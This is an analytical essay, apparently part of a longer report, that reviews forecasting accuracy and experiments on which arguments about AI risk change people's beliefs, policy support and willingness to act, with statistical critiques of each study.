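Researchers often report the accuracy of forecasts as a correlation, $r$, between predicted and true effects. An advocate with two arguments would rather know how often the forecaster picks the better one (pairwise accuracy). If predictions and true effects follow a bivariate normal distribution, which means roughly that each has a bell curve and that they are related in a straight line, the answer is

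$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}.$$

This follows from comparing two messages picked at random. The difference between their predicted effects and the difference between their true effects also have a correlation of $r$. The forecaster is right about which message has the larger effect when both differences have the same sign.

Two normal variables with correlation $r$ can be drawn as the positions of a random point along two directions on a sheet of paper, at an angle of $\arccos(r)$ to each other. The point is equally likely to lie at any angle from the centre, and the two positions have opposite signs for a fraction $\arccos(r)/\pi$ of those angles. The forecaster is right when the signs agree, which has probability $1 - \arccos(r)/\pi$, matching the formula above.

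| Correlation between predicted and true effects | How often the forecaster picks the better message |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

A forecaster whose predictions correlate at 0.3 with actual results still picks the worse of two messages four times out of ten, even though that correlation would be respectable in much of social science. O'Keefe found that the higher-rated message was the more persuasive one 58% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25.

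The formula averages over all pairs of messages, including pairs that are almost equally persuasive, where picking the wrong one makes little difference. Forecasters do better when the gap is wide. If two messages are three standard deviations apart, a forecaster whose predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with the actual effects picks the better one about 75% of the time.

Suppose a campaign uses forecasts to choose one of ten advertisements like those from the 2020 presidential race, with an average effect of 0.8 points and a standard deviation of 0.3. If it knew the true effects and picked the best, it could expect an effect of about 1.26 points, because the best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing by forecast gives that 0.46-point gain over the average multiplied by $r$, the correlation between the forecasts and the true effects.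 With a correlation of 0.3, the chosen advertisement would have an expected effect of 0.94 points. With 0.1, it would be 0.85, little better than the 0.8 expected from choosing at random.

Since professionals disagree so much, averaging their guesses might help, because their individual mistakes would partly cancel. Suppose each forecaster's guesses have a correlation of 0.1 with the truth and 0.05 with any other forecaster's guesses. The average of 20 forecasters' guesses would then have a correlation of about 0.32 with the truth. A group of advocates could do this with little effort by writing down their guesses separately before discussing them, though averaging wouldn't remove a mistake they all share.

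### Where forecasters have done better

The best-known evidence on how well experts predict persuasion concerns mask-wearing, which is only partly a political topic. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, Dimant, Clemente and colleagues (2022) asked 1,034 people, including academics, professionals who apply behavioural science, and laypeople, to predict the results of an experiment. It tested seven messages that encouraged Americans to wear masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. The forecasters predicted how each message would affect Republicans and Democrats on four outcomes: attitudes towards masks, intentions to wear one, signing a pledge, and sharing it.

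Academics and practitioners made clearly smaller forecasting errors than laypeople, but all three groups were too optimistic. Messages with higher forecasts tended to have slightly larger effects.

These results are only weak support for expert judgement. The experiment found no good evidence that any of the seven messages worked. When the true effects are all close to zero, whoever predicts the smallest effects will be the most accurate, so the experts' smaller errors could come entirely from their lower expectations. Also, when a forecaster expected one message to outperform another by half a standard deviation, it outperformed the other by only about 0.015 standard deviations on average.

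Averaging the forecasts of all 1,034 people didn't make them accurate. Across the 56 combinations of message, party and outcome, the correlation between average forecasts and results was −0.03. Among Democrats it was −0.63, so messages with higher forecasts tended to do worse. However, all seven messages were ineffective, so the differences between them may be mostly noise.

Dimant and colleagues also asked the same forecasters to predict what people who saw no persuasive message would think and do, and these forecasts had a correlation of 0.82 with the truth. The forecasters knew where Republicans and Democrats stood on masks but not what would persuade them. An advocate who has talked to many people about AI may well know what the public thinks, and could easily mistake this for knowing what changes people's minds.

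Dimant and colleagues cite earlier research in which forecasters were more successful, predicting surprisingly well which published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the experiments. That task is probably easier, because some findings are real and others are flukes, so the true effects are far apart. Readers can also use clues such as an implausible claim or a small sample, which aren't available when they compare two competent messages on the same subject.

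Language models may become better forecasters than people. In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and others used GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Across 476 effects, the simulated results correlated with the real ones at 0.85, which was at least as accurate as human forecasters. GPT-4 was just as accurate on unpublished experiments, which couldn't have been in its training data.

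By the formula, a correlation of 0.85 means picking the larger of two effects 82% of the time. But the 476 effects came from experiments on many subjects, and some treatments were much stronger than others. The correlation would probably be lower for reasonably good arguments about AI risk, because their effects are harder to tell apart than those of a strong treatment and a weak one. On the other hand, today's models are far more capable than GPT-4. An advocate could ask one to rank a list of arguments at almost no cost, and could first test its predictions on message experiments published after its training ended.

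The clearest case of an experiment outperforming experience comes from Working America, an organisation that canvasses voters door to door. Early in the campaign, it ran field experiments in several states to find out which kinds of voters its canvassers could persuade, then sent the canvassers to those voters. Kalla and Broockman, who were unpaid consultants to the organisation, estimate that in one state this won 5.6 more presidential votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polling, past experience and intuition would have.

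That is a very large gain, given that the average effect of such contact is around zero. But it comes from a single state, and in some elections the experiments found no persuadable group. A group can also look persuadable in one experiment by chance, though follow-up studies found that these voters stayed persuadable until election day. Working America used the experiments to decide whom to talk to, not what to say. Still, its organisers had plenty of experience talking to voters, and without the experiments they would have sent canvassers to the wrong ones.

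### What carries over to AI risk

The estimate of zero effect in general elections is probably too low for AI risk. Kalla and Broockman attribute it to party labels and to voters having already heard the arguments, and AI risk is less partisan and less familiar than a presidential race. It seems more like a ballot measure, where campaigns persuade people. The climate messages' effect of 1 to 4 points seems a better starting guess for how much a short message changes attitudes, though it may also be low, since Americans have argued about climate for decades.

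It is uncertain how long the comparison with ballot measures will hold. Liberals and conservatives have already diverged on the risk of extinction from AI, and most Americans have followed the news of AI companies asking for slower development. If politicians turn AI into a partisan issue and news outlets keep repeating the main arguments, conditions will resemble those in which campaigns persuade nobody.

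Unfamiliarity could also widen the spread between arguments. In the 2018 experiments, advertisements had larger effects on average than in 2020, and their effects varied three to five times as much. Many of the people who saw no advertisement in 2018 had no opinion about the candidates, probably because they didn't know them, so viewers had more to learn from an advertisement. Dropping the people without opinions from the analysis may have distorted the 2018 averages, but Hewitt and colleagues think it didn't distort the spread. If the effects of arguments about AI risk vary as much, choosing the right argument matters more, and experiments and forecasters are more likely to find it.

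AI risk arguments may differ from one another even more than political advertisements do. Two thirty-second advertisements for the same candidate are often similar, while "machines could push us aside as a second species" and "criminals could use AI to build weapons" are different claims. Bostock also found that some versions of the arguments are badly explained. An advocate who has watched people misunderstand an argument can reasonably predict that it will be less persuasive than a clear one.

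There is little reason to think that AI risk advocates forecast persuasion better than political professionals. Broockman and colleagues tested messages about issues, not candidates, so party loyalty to a candidate can't explain why the practitioners predicted poorly. Most of the practitioners wrote messages as part of their job, and some had many years of experience. An AI risk advocate typically has less practice, a stronger personal attachment to certain arguments and no better feedback. Practitioners who called themselves experts on an issue did not predict any better, so advocates' knowledge of AI risk may not help them either.

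None of these experiments involved legislators or speakers who could adjust when a listener looked puzzled. Leticia García Martínez may predict how a British parliamentarian will respond to her briefing far better than a consultant predicts how strangers will respond to a paragraph. But Dimant and colleagues' forecasters show that someone can know an audience well and still be wrong about what will change it.

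An advocate who feels sure that one of two clear, accurate arguments is more persuasive should therefore put the chance of being right much closer to 55% than to 90%. Feeling sure doesn't justify a higher estimate, since years of experience didn't make the professionals any more accurate.

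## Experiments on whether AI risk arguments change beliefs

In 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young had written up ten AI risk arguments for AI Impacts and wanted to know whether the ones they found least compelling would also fail with the public. They checked their own sense of the arguments against the reactions of several hundred strangers, which few people have done. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, which Grace wrote for AI Impacts, calls the work "small and scrappy", but it is still the closest thing to a direct test of advocates' intuition. The first results confused Grace and Young so much that they ran four rounds.

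### Ten arguments and a text about music

About 570 Americans took part, 500 of them in the main round. AI Impacts found them through Positly, a service that recruits people for surveys. Each person went through the same steps:

1. They gave their p(doom), here the chance that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, will cause extinction or substantial disempowerment.
2. They read one of eleven texts.
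3. They said whether they understood the text, what they thought of it, and how compelling it was on a scale from 1 to 5.
4. They gave their p(doom) again.

Ten of the texts were real arguments and the eleventh was a control. Grace and Young introduced all eleven as arguments that AI might threaten humanity, but the control argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

Before reading anything, people in the polls gave an average p(doom) of 24% and a median of 11%. In the main round, 20% of people gave a higher number after reading, 15% gave a lower one and 65% didn't change their answer. Among readers of the ten real arguments, the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

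Even the direction of this change is a little uncertain. If 100 of the 500 people moved up and 75 moved down, a split at least that uneven would happen about 7% of the time if both directions were equally likely.

The table groups the texts by how much they raised p(doom). The main ideas come from AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*. An asterisk marks the texts that Grace and Young considered worst.

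| Effect on p(doom) | Text | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Human non-alignment | AI could give some people the power to create a future that others would find catastrophic |
| Highest | Catastrophic tools | AI could speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and put them in more hands |
| Highest | Speed | Events could move too fast for people to make meaningful choices |
| Middle | Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI could dominate humans the same way |
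| Middle | Competent non-aligned agents | Highly capable AI systems could pursue goals that conflict with human welfare |
| Middle | Inferiority | People could leave most decisions to more competent AI systems and lose control of the future |
| Low | Powerful black boxes* | Nobody understands the mechanisms inside AI systems, so they may do harm nobody intended |
| Low | Multi-agent dynamics* | AI could intensify competition that leaves everyone worse off |
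| Low | Large impacts* | AI will change the world a great deal, and large changes bring large risks |
| Low | Music (control)* | AI could contribute substantially to music production |
| Lowest | Expert opinion | Experts give a substantial probability to extinction or similar disempowerment |

Grace notes that the top three arguments are about ordinary human processes getting out of control, while the next three are about dangerous new agents. This fits the Quinnipiac finding that more Americans fear people using AI for harm than fear autonomous AI. This match also suggests that arguments can still move people in a direction they already lean. Three arguments that advocates often use (nobody understands AI systems, competition pushes everyone into taking risks, and experts are worried) resemble texts at the bottom of the table.

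Grace found that people's ratings of how compelling the texts were and changes in p(doom) were related, but not closely. All eleven texts had average ratings between 2 and 3. The music text had the third-highest rating but was third from last at raising p(doom). Some readers may have thought it made a good case about music.

### How little 45 people can settle

With 500 people and eleven texts, about 45 people read each text. In a typical group, nine people moved up and seven moved down, so two or three people answering differently could have changed a text's place in the table.

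Suppose the 35% of people who changed their answer moved by about 15 points each. The changes would then have a standard deviation of about 9 points, and the margin of error on the difference between two texts would be

$$1.96 \times 9 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{45}} \approx 3.7$$

points either way, nearly three times the average rise. Even if all eleven texts were equally persuasive, the best and worst would typically finish more than 4 points apart by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.3 points, Grace and Young would have needed about 750 readers per text.

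The comparison with the control has the same problem. About 455 people read one of the ten arguments, but only 45 read the control text about music, so the margin of error on the difference is about 2.8 points. Even if p(doom) had not changed among the people who read about music, a 1.3-point rise among those who read an argument would be too small to show that the arguments raised p(doom) more than the control did.

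Still, Grace and Young's intuition was fairly accurate. The three real arguments they considered worst all ranked in the bottom four of ten, which would happen about one time in thirty if they had picked three at random. This fits the idea that experienced people can recognize weak arguments even if they can't rank good ones.

Two things make the result less impressive. Grace doesn't say whether they wrote down their ranking before seeing the results, so hindsight may have helped. They also wrote the arguments themselves, and may have put less effort into the ones they didn't believe. For instance, the summary of the argument from large impacts has only two steps: AI will have very large impacts, and large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks.

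### Why the appeal to experts may have backfired

The argument from expert opinion finished last. Grace and Young did not count it among the worst arguments, and Grace found the result interesting because people so often point to expert opinion in public. It probably finished last because its text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts put on human extinction or similar disempowerment. One reader of the results suggested that people had shifted their own answers towards that number.

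The median participant started at 11%, so more than half had probably given a figure above 5%. Someone who had said 20% and then learned that experts say 5% had a good reason to lower their answer, particularly if they trusted the experts. The argument may therefore have been quite persuasive, but it may have lowered estimates that an advocate would want to raise.

A different figure from the same kind of survey might have had the opposite effect. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median answer to a similar question was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%, which is above what the typical AI Impacts participant believed. Quoting only the mean without explanation, however, would mislead people about what the typical researcher believes.

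The poll also provides little evidence about appeals to experts that don't include a number. García Martínez's list of signatories, for instance, gives lawmakers no low estimate to adopt. Other advocates try to make a fairly small number alarming by comparing it with everyday risks. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. This comparison gives people a reason to see 10% as intolerable, even if it is lower than their own estimate. It could lower their p(doom) while making them more willing to support regulation.

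Expert opinion also did badly among people who already knew the subject. Readers of the forum LessWrong voted it the least compelling argument on the same list, according to a comment under *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One commenter wrote that AI experts had a poor record of predicting the field's progress, and another that the experts themselves must have been persuaded by something else. Neither objection was about 5% being too low.

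### Counterarguments and the form of the question

In the first round, Grace and Young listed short counterarguments under each argument. Below the "second species" argument, for example, readers may have seen the objection that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't clearly dominated them. Of the 40 people whose answers Grace reports, 21 lowered their p(doom), 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. If people who changed their p(doom) were equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in eighty.

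Many of these people lowered their estimates while saying they found the argument fairly compelling. One rated an argument 4 out of 5 and lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments in the second and fourth rounds, p(doom) rose overall. They did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments, so other differences between the rounds could have contributed. But the change is large enough that the counterarguments probably account for much of it.

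The counterarguments had an unfair advantage because they came last and nobody answered them. A reader of the poll suggested following each one with a reply. At the Harvard book event, where Soares could answer Kestin's counterarguments, the average p(doom) rose. An argument may therefore be persuasive alone, unpersuasive when an opponent has the last word, and persuasive again when its advocate can reply. For an advocate preparing for a public debate, testing an argument against opposition is more useful than testing it alone.

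The way people entered their answers also made a large difference. Some typed a number in a box, some used a slider, and some chose a range by pressing a button. Those who used sliders changed their answers much more often, in both directions. Grace's explanation is that it's hard to hit the same number twice on a slider if you don't remember it. If so, many of these changes had nothing to do with the arguments.

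People who answered with buttons gave substantially lower probabilities before they had read anything. Two of the buttons were "less than 1%" and "1–5%", and Young thinks these made low answers seem more acceptable. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely might type 5% into an empty box because it sounds like a small number, but would see from the buttons that much lower answers are allowed. The lowest option at the Harvard event was "under 5%", so some of the difference between that audience's estimates and other people's may come from the choice of ranges.

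When people answer by clicking a button for a range, the researcher also has to assign a number to each range. AI Impacts used roughly the geometric mean, which turns "5–25%" into about 11%, while the midpoint is 15%. A move from "1–5%" to "5–25%" therefore counts as a rise of about 9 points with geometric means and 12 points with midpoints.

Percentage points may not even be the best unit. A commenter on LessWrong preferred odds, because the same evidence moves people by different amounts depending on where they start. If an argument multiplies a person's odds of catastrophe by $k$, a starting probability $p$ becomes

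$$p' = \frac{kp}{1 - p + kp}.$$

An argument that doubles the odds ($k = 2$) moves someone from 2% to about 4%, or from 50% to about 67%. An argument can therefore look much more persuasive than an equally good one if, by chance, a few more of its readers start near 50%. For someone at the median of 11%, a rise of 1.3 points multiplies the odds by about 1.13, which is very weak evidence for a whole argument to provide.

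### When half the audience seems to change its mind

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about threats to human survival, got results that look far more impressive. In April 2023 it gave 350 Americans one of seven news articles or videos about the danger from AI, with 50 people per item. After an item from The Economist, 52% of people showed what the Observatory calls increased awareness. The rate was 48% each for items from CNN and CNBC and for an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in Time, and about 30% for two items from Fox News. In an earlier round, which began in December 2022, rates ranged from 26% to 64%.

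These rates, effectively conversion rates, come from an open-ended question. According to Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, participants list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, in order of probability. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" does not. A person counts as a success if they add AI to the list or move it higher after seeing the news item.

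Participants in the same surveys also estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction. In April 2023, the average estimate rose by between 4 points (for a second Time article and the Fox News article) and 11 points (for Yudkowsky's). So an item could "convert" about half of its audience while raising their average estimate by less than 10 points.

Part of the gap arises because the conversion rate is the share of people who convert, however little their estimates change. Someone might give climate change a 6% chance of causing extinction, a pandemic 5%, an asteroid 3% and AI 2.9%. If a video raises their estimate for AI to 3.1%, AI enters their top three and they count as converted, though their p(doom) has risen by only 0.2 percentage points. If 40 people in a group of 100 changed this way and the rest didn't change, the conversion rate would be 40% and the average p(doom) would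 rise by 0.08 percentage points.

The measure can also change without any change in belief. People asked for three causes of extinction list what comes to mind, and someone who has just watched a video about AI will probably think of AI. The list is therefore a reasonable measure of whether people connect AI with extinction, which is what the Observatory set out to learn, but a much worse measure of whether they think extinction is likely.

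Finally, the conversion rate counts rises but not falls. By the same rule, AI Impacts could have reported that its texts converted 20% of people in the main round without mentioning the 15% who moved the other way.

The rises of 4 to 11 points in probability are still several times larger than the 1.3-point rise AI Impacts found. Full articles and interviews probably persuade people more than a short argument does. The subject was also newer in April 2023, when only about 12% of participants listed AI before seeing anything, and people new to the subject also changed their views most at the Harvard event. But the Observatory had no control group, and some of the rise may come from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

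The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive, since over 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, compared with around 58% for Fox News. This is hard to establish with 50 people per item. If all seven items were equally effective, with a true conversion rate of about 43%, the best and worst would typically differ by 19 percentage points by chance, and the actual gap was 22. The items also differed in content. The Fox News video was about the White House's response to concerns about AI, while The Economist's was about how to stop AI from going rogue. The Fox News video nonetheless raised p(doom) by about 8 points, as did The Economist's.

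Repeating the study today would probably give lower conversion rates, even with equally persuasive items, because more people already list AI. The share is now 34%, according to the title of a later update, Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. That leaves at most 66% who could add AI, compared with 88% in April 2023.

### Headlines tested against no headlines

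*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence that warnings about extinction change what people believe. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants in each group saw five news headlines with short opening texts on one topic: existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

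The existential headlines raised people's average rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by 0.28 if 28 in every 100 people raised their rating by one point and the rest didn't change theirs. With hundreds of people in each group, these results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

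Here too, the result depended on the answer format. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the scale's range, compared with 6% on the five-point scale. The rise on the ten-point scale was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. They had registered 69 in advance, and even if all were false, unadjusted tests at the usual 5% level would have "confirmed" about three on average.

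The increase in perceived capability does not show that p(doom) increased, because the question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a harm, and a person can think AI is capable of destroying humanity without expecting it to. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact. But the answers about impact are hard to take literally, because people rated existential risks as having about the same impact as immediate harms.

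The experiments mainly tested a common criticism, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does already. If so, the existential headlines should have lowered concern about immediate harms. Only the second experiment showed any sign of this. People who saw those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after adjustment. In the larger third experiment, the estimated difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, and the true difference could easily be zero. In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points on a five-point scale.

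Advocates who talk about extinction therefore have little reason to fear that listeners will stop caring about deepfakes or jobs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this finding is about individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Extinction warnings could still take attention away from other harms in politics, because legislatures have limited time, even if individuals can become more worried about every risk at once.

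Hoes and Gilardi's experiment doesn't show which extinction argument is most persuasive, because everyone in the existential group saw headlines of the same kind. AI Impacts compared different arguments but had too few participants to rank them. A good ranking would need AI Impacts' variety of arguments and a sample closer in size to Hoes and Gilardi's.

### AI experts who read a warning

AI experts have already heard more about AI than the public has, and may be harder to move. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers, and randomly assigned each to read one of four texts:

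- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, about the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people want
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning that is mostly about other technologies
- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, with a vivid scenario set in the near future
- a Wired article about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk and served as a baseline

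Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Field found that they became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was not statistically significant. The experts rated the arguments in Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing, but here too the texts did not differ significantly in how much they changed beliefs.

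Field takes the weak response as support for the view that experts' worldviews are hard to shift, but the experiment was too small to show this. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per text. If changes on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin of error on the difference between two texts would be almost half a point. Russell's excerpt could have moved experts by about a quarter of a point, as much as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines moved the public, and Field would probably have missed it.

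The written comments were more informative. Several experts objected to extrapolating from trends on a graph, and one saw only "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

### Films and books

Advocates now put much of their effort into longer and more expensive formats that these experiments didn't test. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* describes a documentary in which director Daniel Roher interviews prominent supporters and critics of AI for a mainstream cinema audience. There appears to be no randomized test of the film's effect on viewers' beliefs. For *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the closest evidence is the Harvard survey, which measured the effect of an evening with one of the book's authors, not the effect of reading it.

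ControlAI sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that received 1.8 million views (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If the episode raised viewers' p(doom) by as much as AI Impacts' short texts did, the effect on each viewer would be tiny, but it would reach far more people than García Martínez could brief. The number of views doesn't show whether the episode had even that effect, or whether it left some viewers less worried.

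## Experiments on whether AI risk messages change policy support and action

A video could get some viewers to write to a representative without changing their p(doom), or frighten them without getting anyone to act. Advocates who want a new law or a protest movement therefore need experiments that measure policy support and action directly. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, sought money for such experiments in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. The group wrote that majorities worry about AI but few people join campaigns or pressure politicians, and that there was virtually no research on how to mobilize them.

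### Eleven arguments in Britain

The lab's March 2026 trial involved 3,467 British adults. The lab preregistered the trial, recording its plans in advance so that it had less freedom to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. The trial compared 11 arguments about harms including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction. The lab measured how willing people were to act and also gave them a real petition for AI regulation to sign.

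In Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), the lab reports that environmental harm ranked first, job losses much lower and extinction last. The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives index scores of 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job loss, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction.

The index doesn't show how far apart the arguments were, though the gap in scores looks large. No argument makes everybody completely willing to act, so the lab presumably rescaled the results to give the top one 100. It's less clear what zero means. Extinction came last and scored 14, so zero can't be the weakest argument's score. It might be the average of a control group or some other fixed point.

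Suppose people rated their willingness from 1 to 7, and zero on the index stood for an average rating of 3. Two very different sets of results would then produce the same index:

| Argument | Index | Average rating if differences are small | Average rating if differences are large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 | 3.10 | 4.00 |
| Job loss | 58 | 3.06 | 3.58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 | 3.04 | 3.38 |
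| Extinction | 14 | 3.01 | 3.14 |

If each person read one argument, each argument had about 315 readers. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error on the difference between two arguments would be about 0.23 points. The whole ranking could be due to chance if the differences were small. If they were large, environmental harm would rank clearly above job loss, and both would rank clearly above extinction, but job loss and harm to relationships would be too close to separate.

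Neither the article nor the post gives the averages behind the index or the answers of people who read no argument. If people who read no argument had an average rating of 3.05, for example, then in the "small" column the extinction argument would have made readers slightly less willing to act.

The extinction message probably didn't rank last just by chance, since it also ranked last when Trippenbach and colleagues asked Americans which messages would make them act. But the index doesn't show whether advocates who switched from extinction to the environment would produce many more activists or hardly any more.

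The petition is a better measure because signing it is an action, not a prediction about one's own behavior. More than a quarter of participants had signed by the end of the study, according to the forum post. That figure covers all participants, so it doesn't show whether people who read about the environment signed more often than people who read about extinction. With 315 readers per argument, the margin of error for that comparison would be about 7 percentage points, too large to distinguish signing rates of 29% and 23%. The lab would have needed about 7,500 readers per argument to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference.

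The result for job losses should worry anyone who relies on conversations. The lab notes in Waging Nonviolence that jobs are the issue people mention most without prompting. An advocate who lets listeners raise their own fears will therefore hear about jobs often, and could easily conclude that jobs are the best subject for a campaign. In the trial, the people who raised a subject most often did not seem most willing to act on it.

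One possible reason is that residents can object to a data centre at several stages, including the planning application, the zoning decision, the water permit and approval by elected officials. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who felt he could do nothing about self-driving trucks, has no planning meeting where he could object to them. The trial compared topics but didn't test this explanation for the differences between them.

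The lab's funding appeal also lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent donors, and the fund has put more than a third of its 2026 grants into groups that organize around data centres and AI. The article calls on climate organizers and funders to take up the issue. None of this suggests that anything is wrong with the data, and preregistration limits what a researcher can do with them. A replication by someone with no stake in climate politics would still be useful.

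### Whether anger makes people act

Anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action in the trial, ahead of fear and anxiety. The forum post makes the stronger claim that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. The lab randomly assigned the arguments people read, but not how angry they felt, so this association doesn't show that making people angry would lead them to act.

Anger can predict willingness to act without causing it. Suppose 30 of 100 readers already dislike technology companies. All 30 get angry at whatever they read about AI, and half of them are willing to act. The other 70 stay calm, and 10% of them are willing to act. Angry readers would be five times as likely as calm ones to be willing to act, even if making the calm readers angry would not make any more of them willing.

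The lab had expected anger to matter. Nine months before the trial, in an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), it put anger first among five ingredients of a successful movement. The pattern is more credible because the lab predicted it. But the earlier evidence from movements may have the same weakness, because people who join protests may have been angrier than others to begin with.

A more recent trial by the lab comes closer to a test, although it was about the right to protest and not about AI. Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, randomly assigned 3,493 British adults to read either an unrelated control text or a short text that took one of five approaches:

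- protest is a basic right under threat
- the police and courts treat protesters unfairly
- protest works, with examples of campaigns that won
- powers aimed at one cause can be turned on any cause
- companies use the courts to shut down protest

All five approaches made attitudes to protest rights more positive. The text about companies changed people's views of the current restrictions most, mainly by making them angry, and also raised their stated willingness to act. But only the examples of successful protests, which had the smallest effect on attitudes, got more people to click through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their member of Parliament.

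If anger were enough to make people click, the text about companies should also have raised clicks. It may have had an effect too small for the trial to detect, since even the most successful text raised clicks by only 2 percentage points, or about a dozen people in a group of about 580. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone bases a campaign on it.

Ostarek and colleagues think the examples worked mainly because they made people believe that protest can make a difference and feel that the new laws could affect them. They estimate that these two changes account for about 63% of the effect on willingness to act. This explanation has the same problem as the one about anger in the AI trial, because people who became more hopeful after reading the same text may have differed from the others in many ways.

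The trial also suggests that campaigners can misjudge which messages work. Most messages about protest rights in Britain say that a basic right is under threat, and campaigners had chosen their approach mainly from qualitative research and experience. That message improved attitudes but made people no more willing to act than an unrelated text did. Campaigners who used it may well have met a lot of agreement and taken this as a sign that it was working. An AI risk advocate who hears "you're absolutely right" after a talk could make the same mistake.

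Each approach in the protest trial had more than 30 different texts, so one badly written text could not lower an approach's result by much. Trippenbach and colleagues used only three messages per theme, which left their results more exposed to the quality of a single message. Rankings of AI risk arguments would be much easier to trust if researchers tested each argument with many texts.

### Messages about AI's energy use

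Americans also respond to arguments about AI and the environment. In a preregistered experiment, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta assigned 2,142 Americans to one of four messages or a control group. The messages described AI's effect on the environment as either positive or negative and came from either a scientist or a journalist.

The negative messages increased support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies. The experiment had a control group, so it shows that the messages changed people's views, not just how the messages ranked against each other. This is the clearest evidence here that an argument about an everyday harm from AI can change what people want the government to do. The experiment didn't test arguments about jobs or extinction, so it can't show that environmental arguments are the most persuasive.

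The positive messages had the opposite effect. They increased support for subsidizing the adoption of AI-enabled technology and made people keener on AI-enabled appliances. Companies that promise to save energy with AI are therefore obvious opponents for an environmental campaign against AI. Such a promise probably carries less weight in a fight over a particular site and its water or electricity, as in Waging Nonviolence's Dutch and Chilean examples, but it could carry more in a national debate. In Grace and Young's first poll, short counterarguments seemed to push people's p(doom) down, which suggests that an argument can be persuasive alone but much less so when people also hear the other side.

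Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference. If the groups were equal in size, about 860 people heard from each, enough to detect a difference of 0.14 standard deviations 80% of the time. Other messengers might matter more. Scientists and journalists are both fairly ordinary sources of news about energy, while a warning from the head of an AI company is unusual because it seems to go against the speaker's interests. Still, advocates may gain more from improving the message than from searching for the right person to deliver it.

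### Why different studies have different winners

Campaigners can now find a study to support almost any choice of subject:

| Study | Participants | Outcome | What came first | What came last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Americans, October 2025 | Which messages people said would make them act | Jobs | Existential risk |
| Social Change Lab | British adults, March 2026 | Stated willingness to act | Environmental harm | Extinction |
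| AI Impacts | Americans, 2024 | Change in p(doom) | AI giving some people the power to create a terrible future, and two similar arguments | Expert opinion |

The disagreement between the first two is smaller than it looks. None of Trippenbach and colleagues' messages was about the environment, so the environment could not have won. Both studies put jobs above harm to people's minds or relationships, and both put extinction at the bottom. (Three subjects would fall in the same order by chance one time in six, so this agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence.)

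Both studies also relied on people's predictions of what they would do, so their results could agree because those predictions were wrong in the same way. Random assignment makes the comparison between arguments fair, but it doesn't ensure that people will act as they predicted.

AI Impacts compared only arguments about existential risk, and the argument that raised p(doom) most might still not lead more people to sign a petition. Similarly, Hoes and Gilardi's headlines affected people's beliefs, but warning about extinction could still be a poor way to get people to act.

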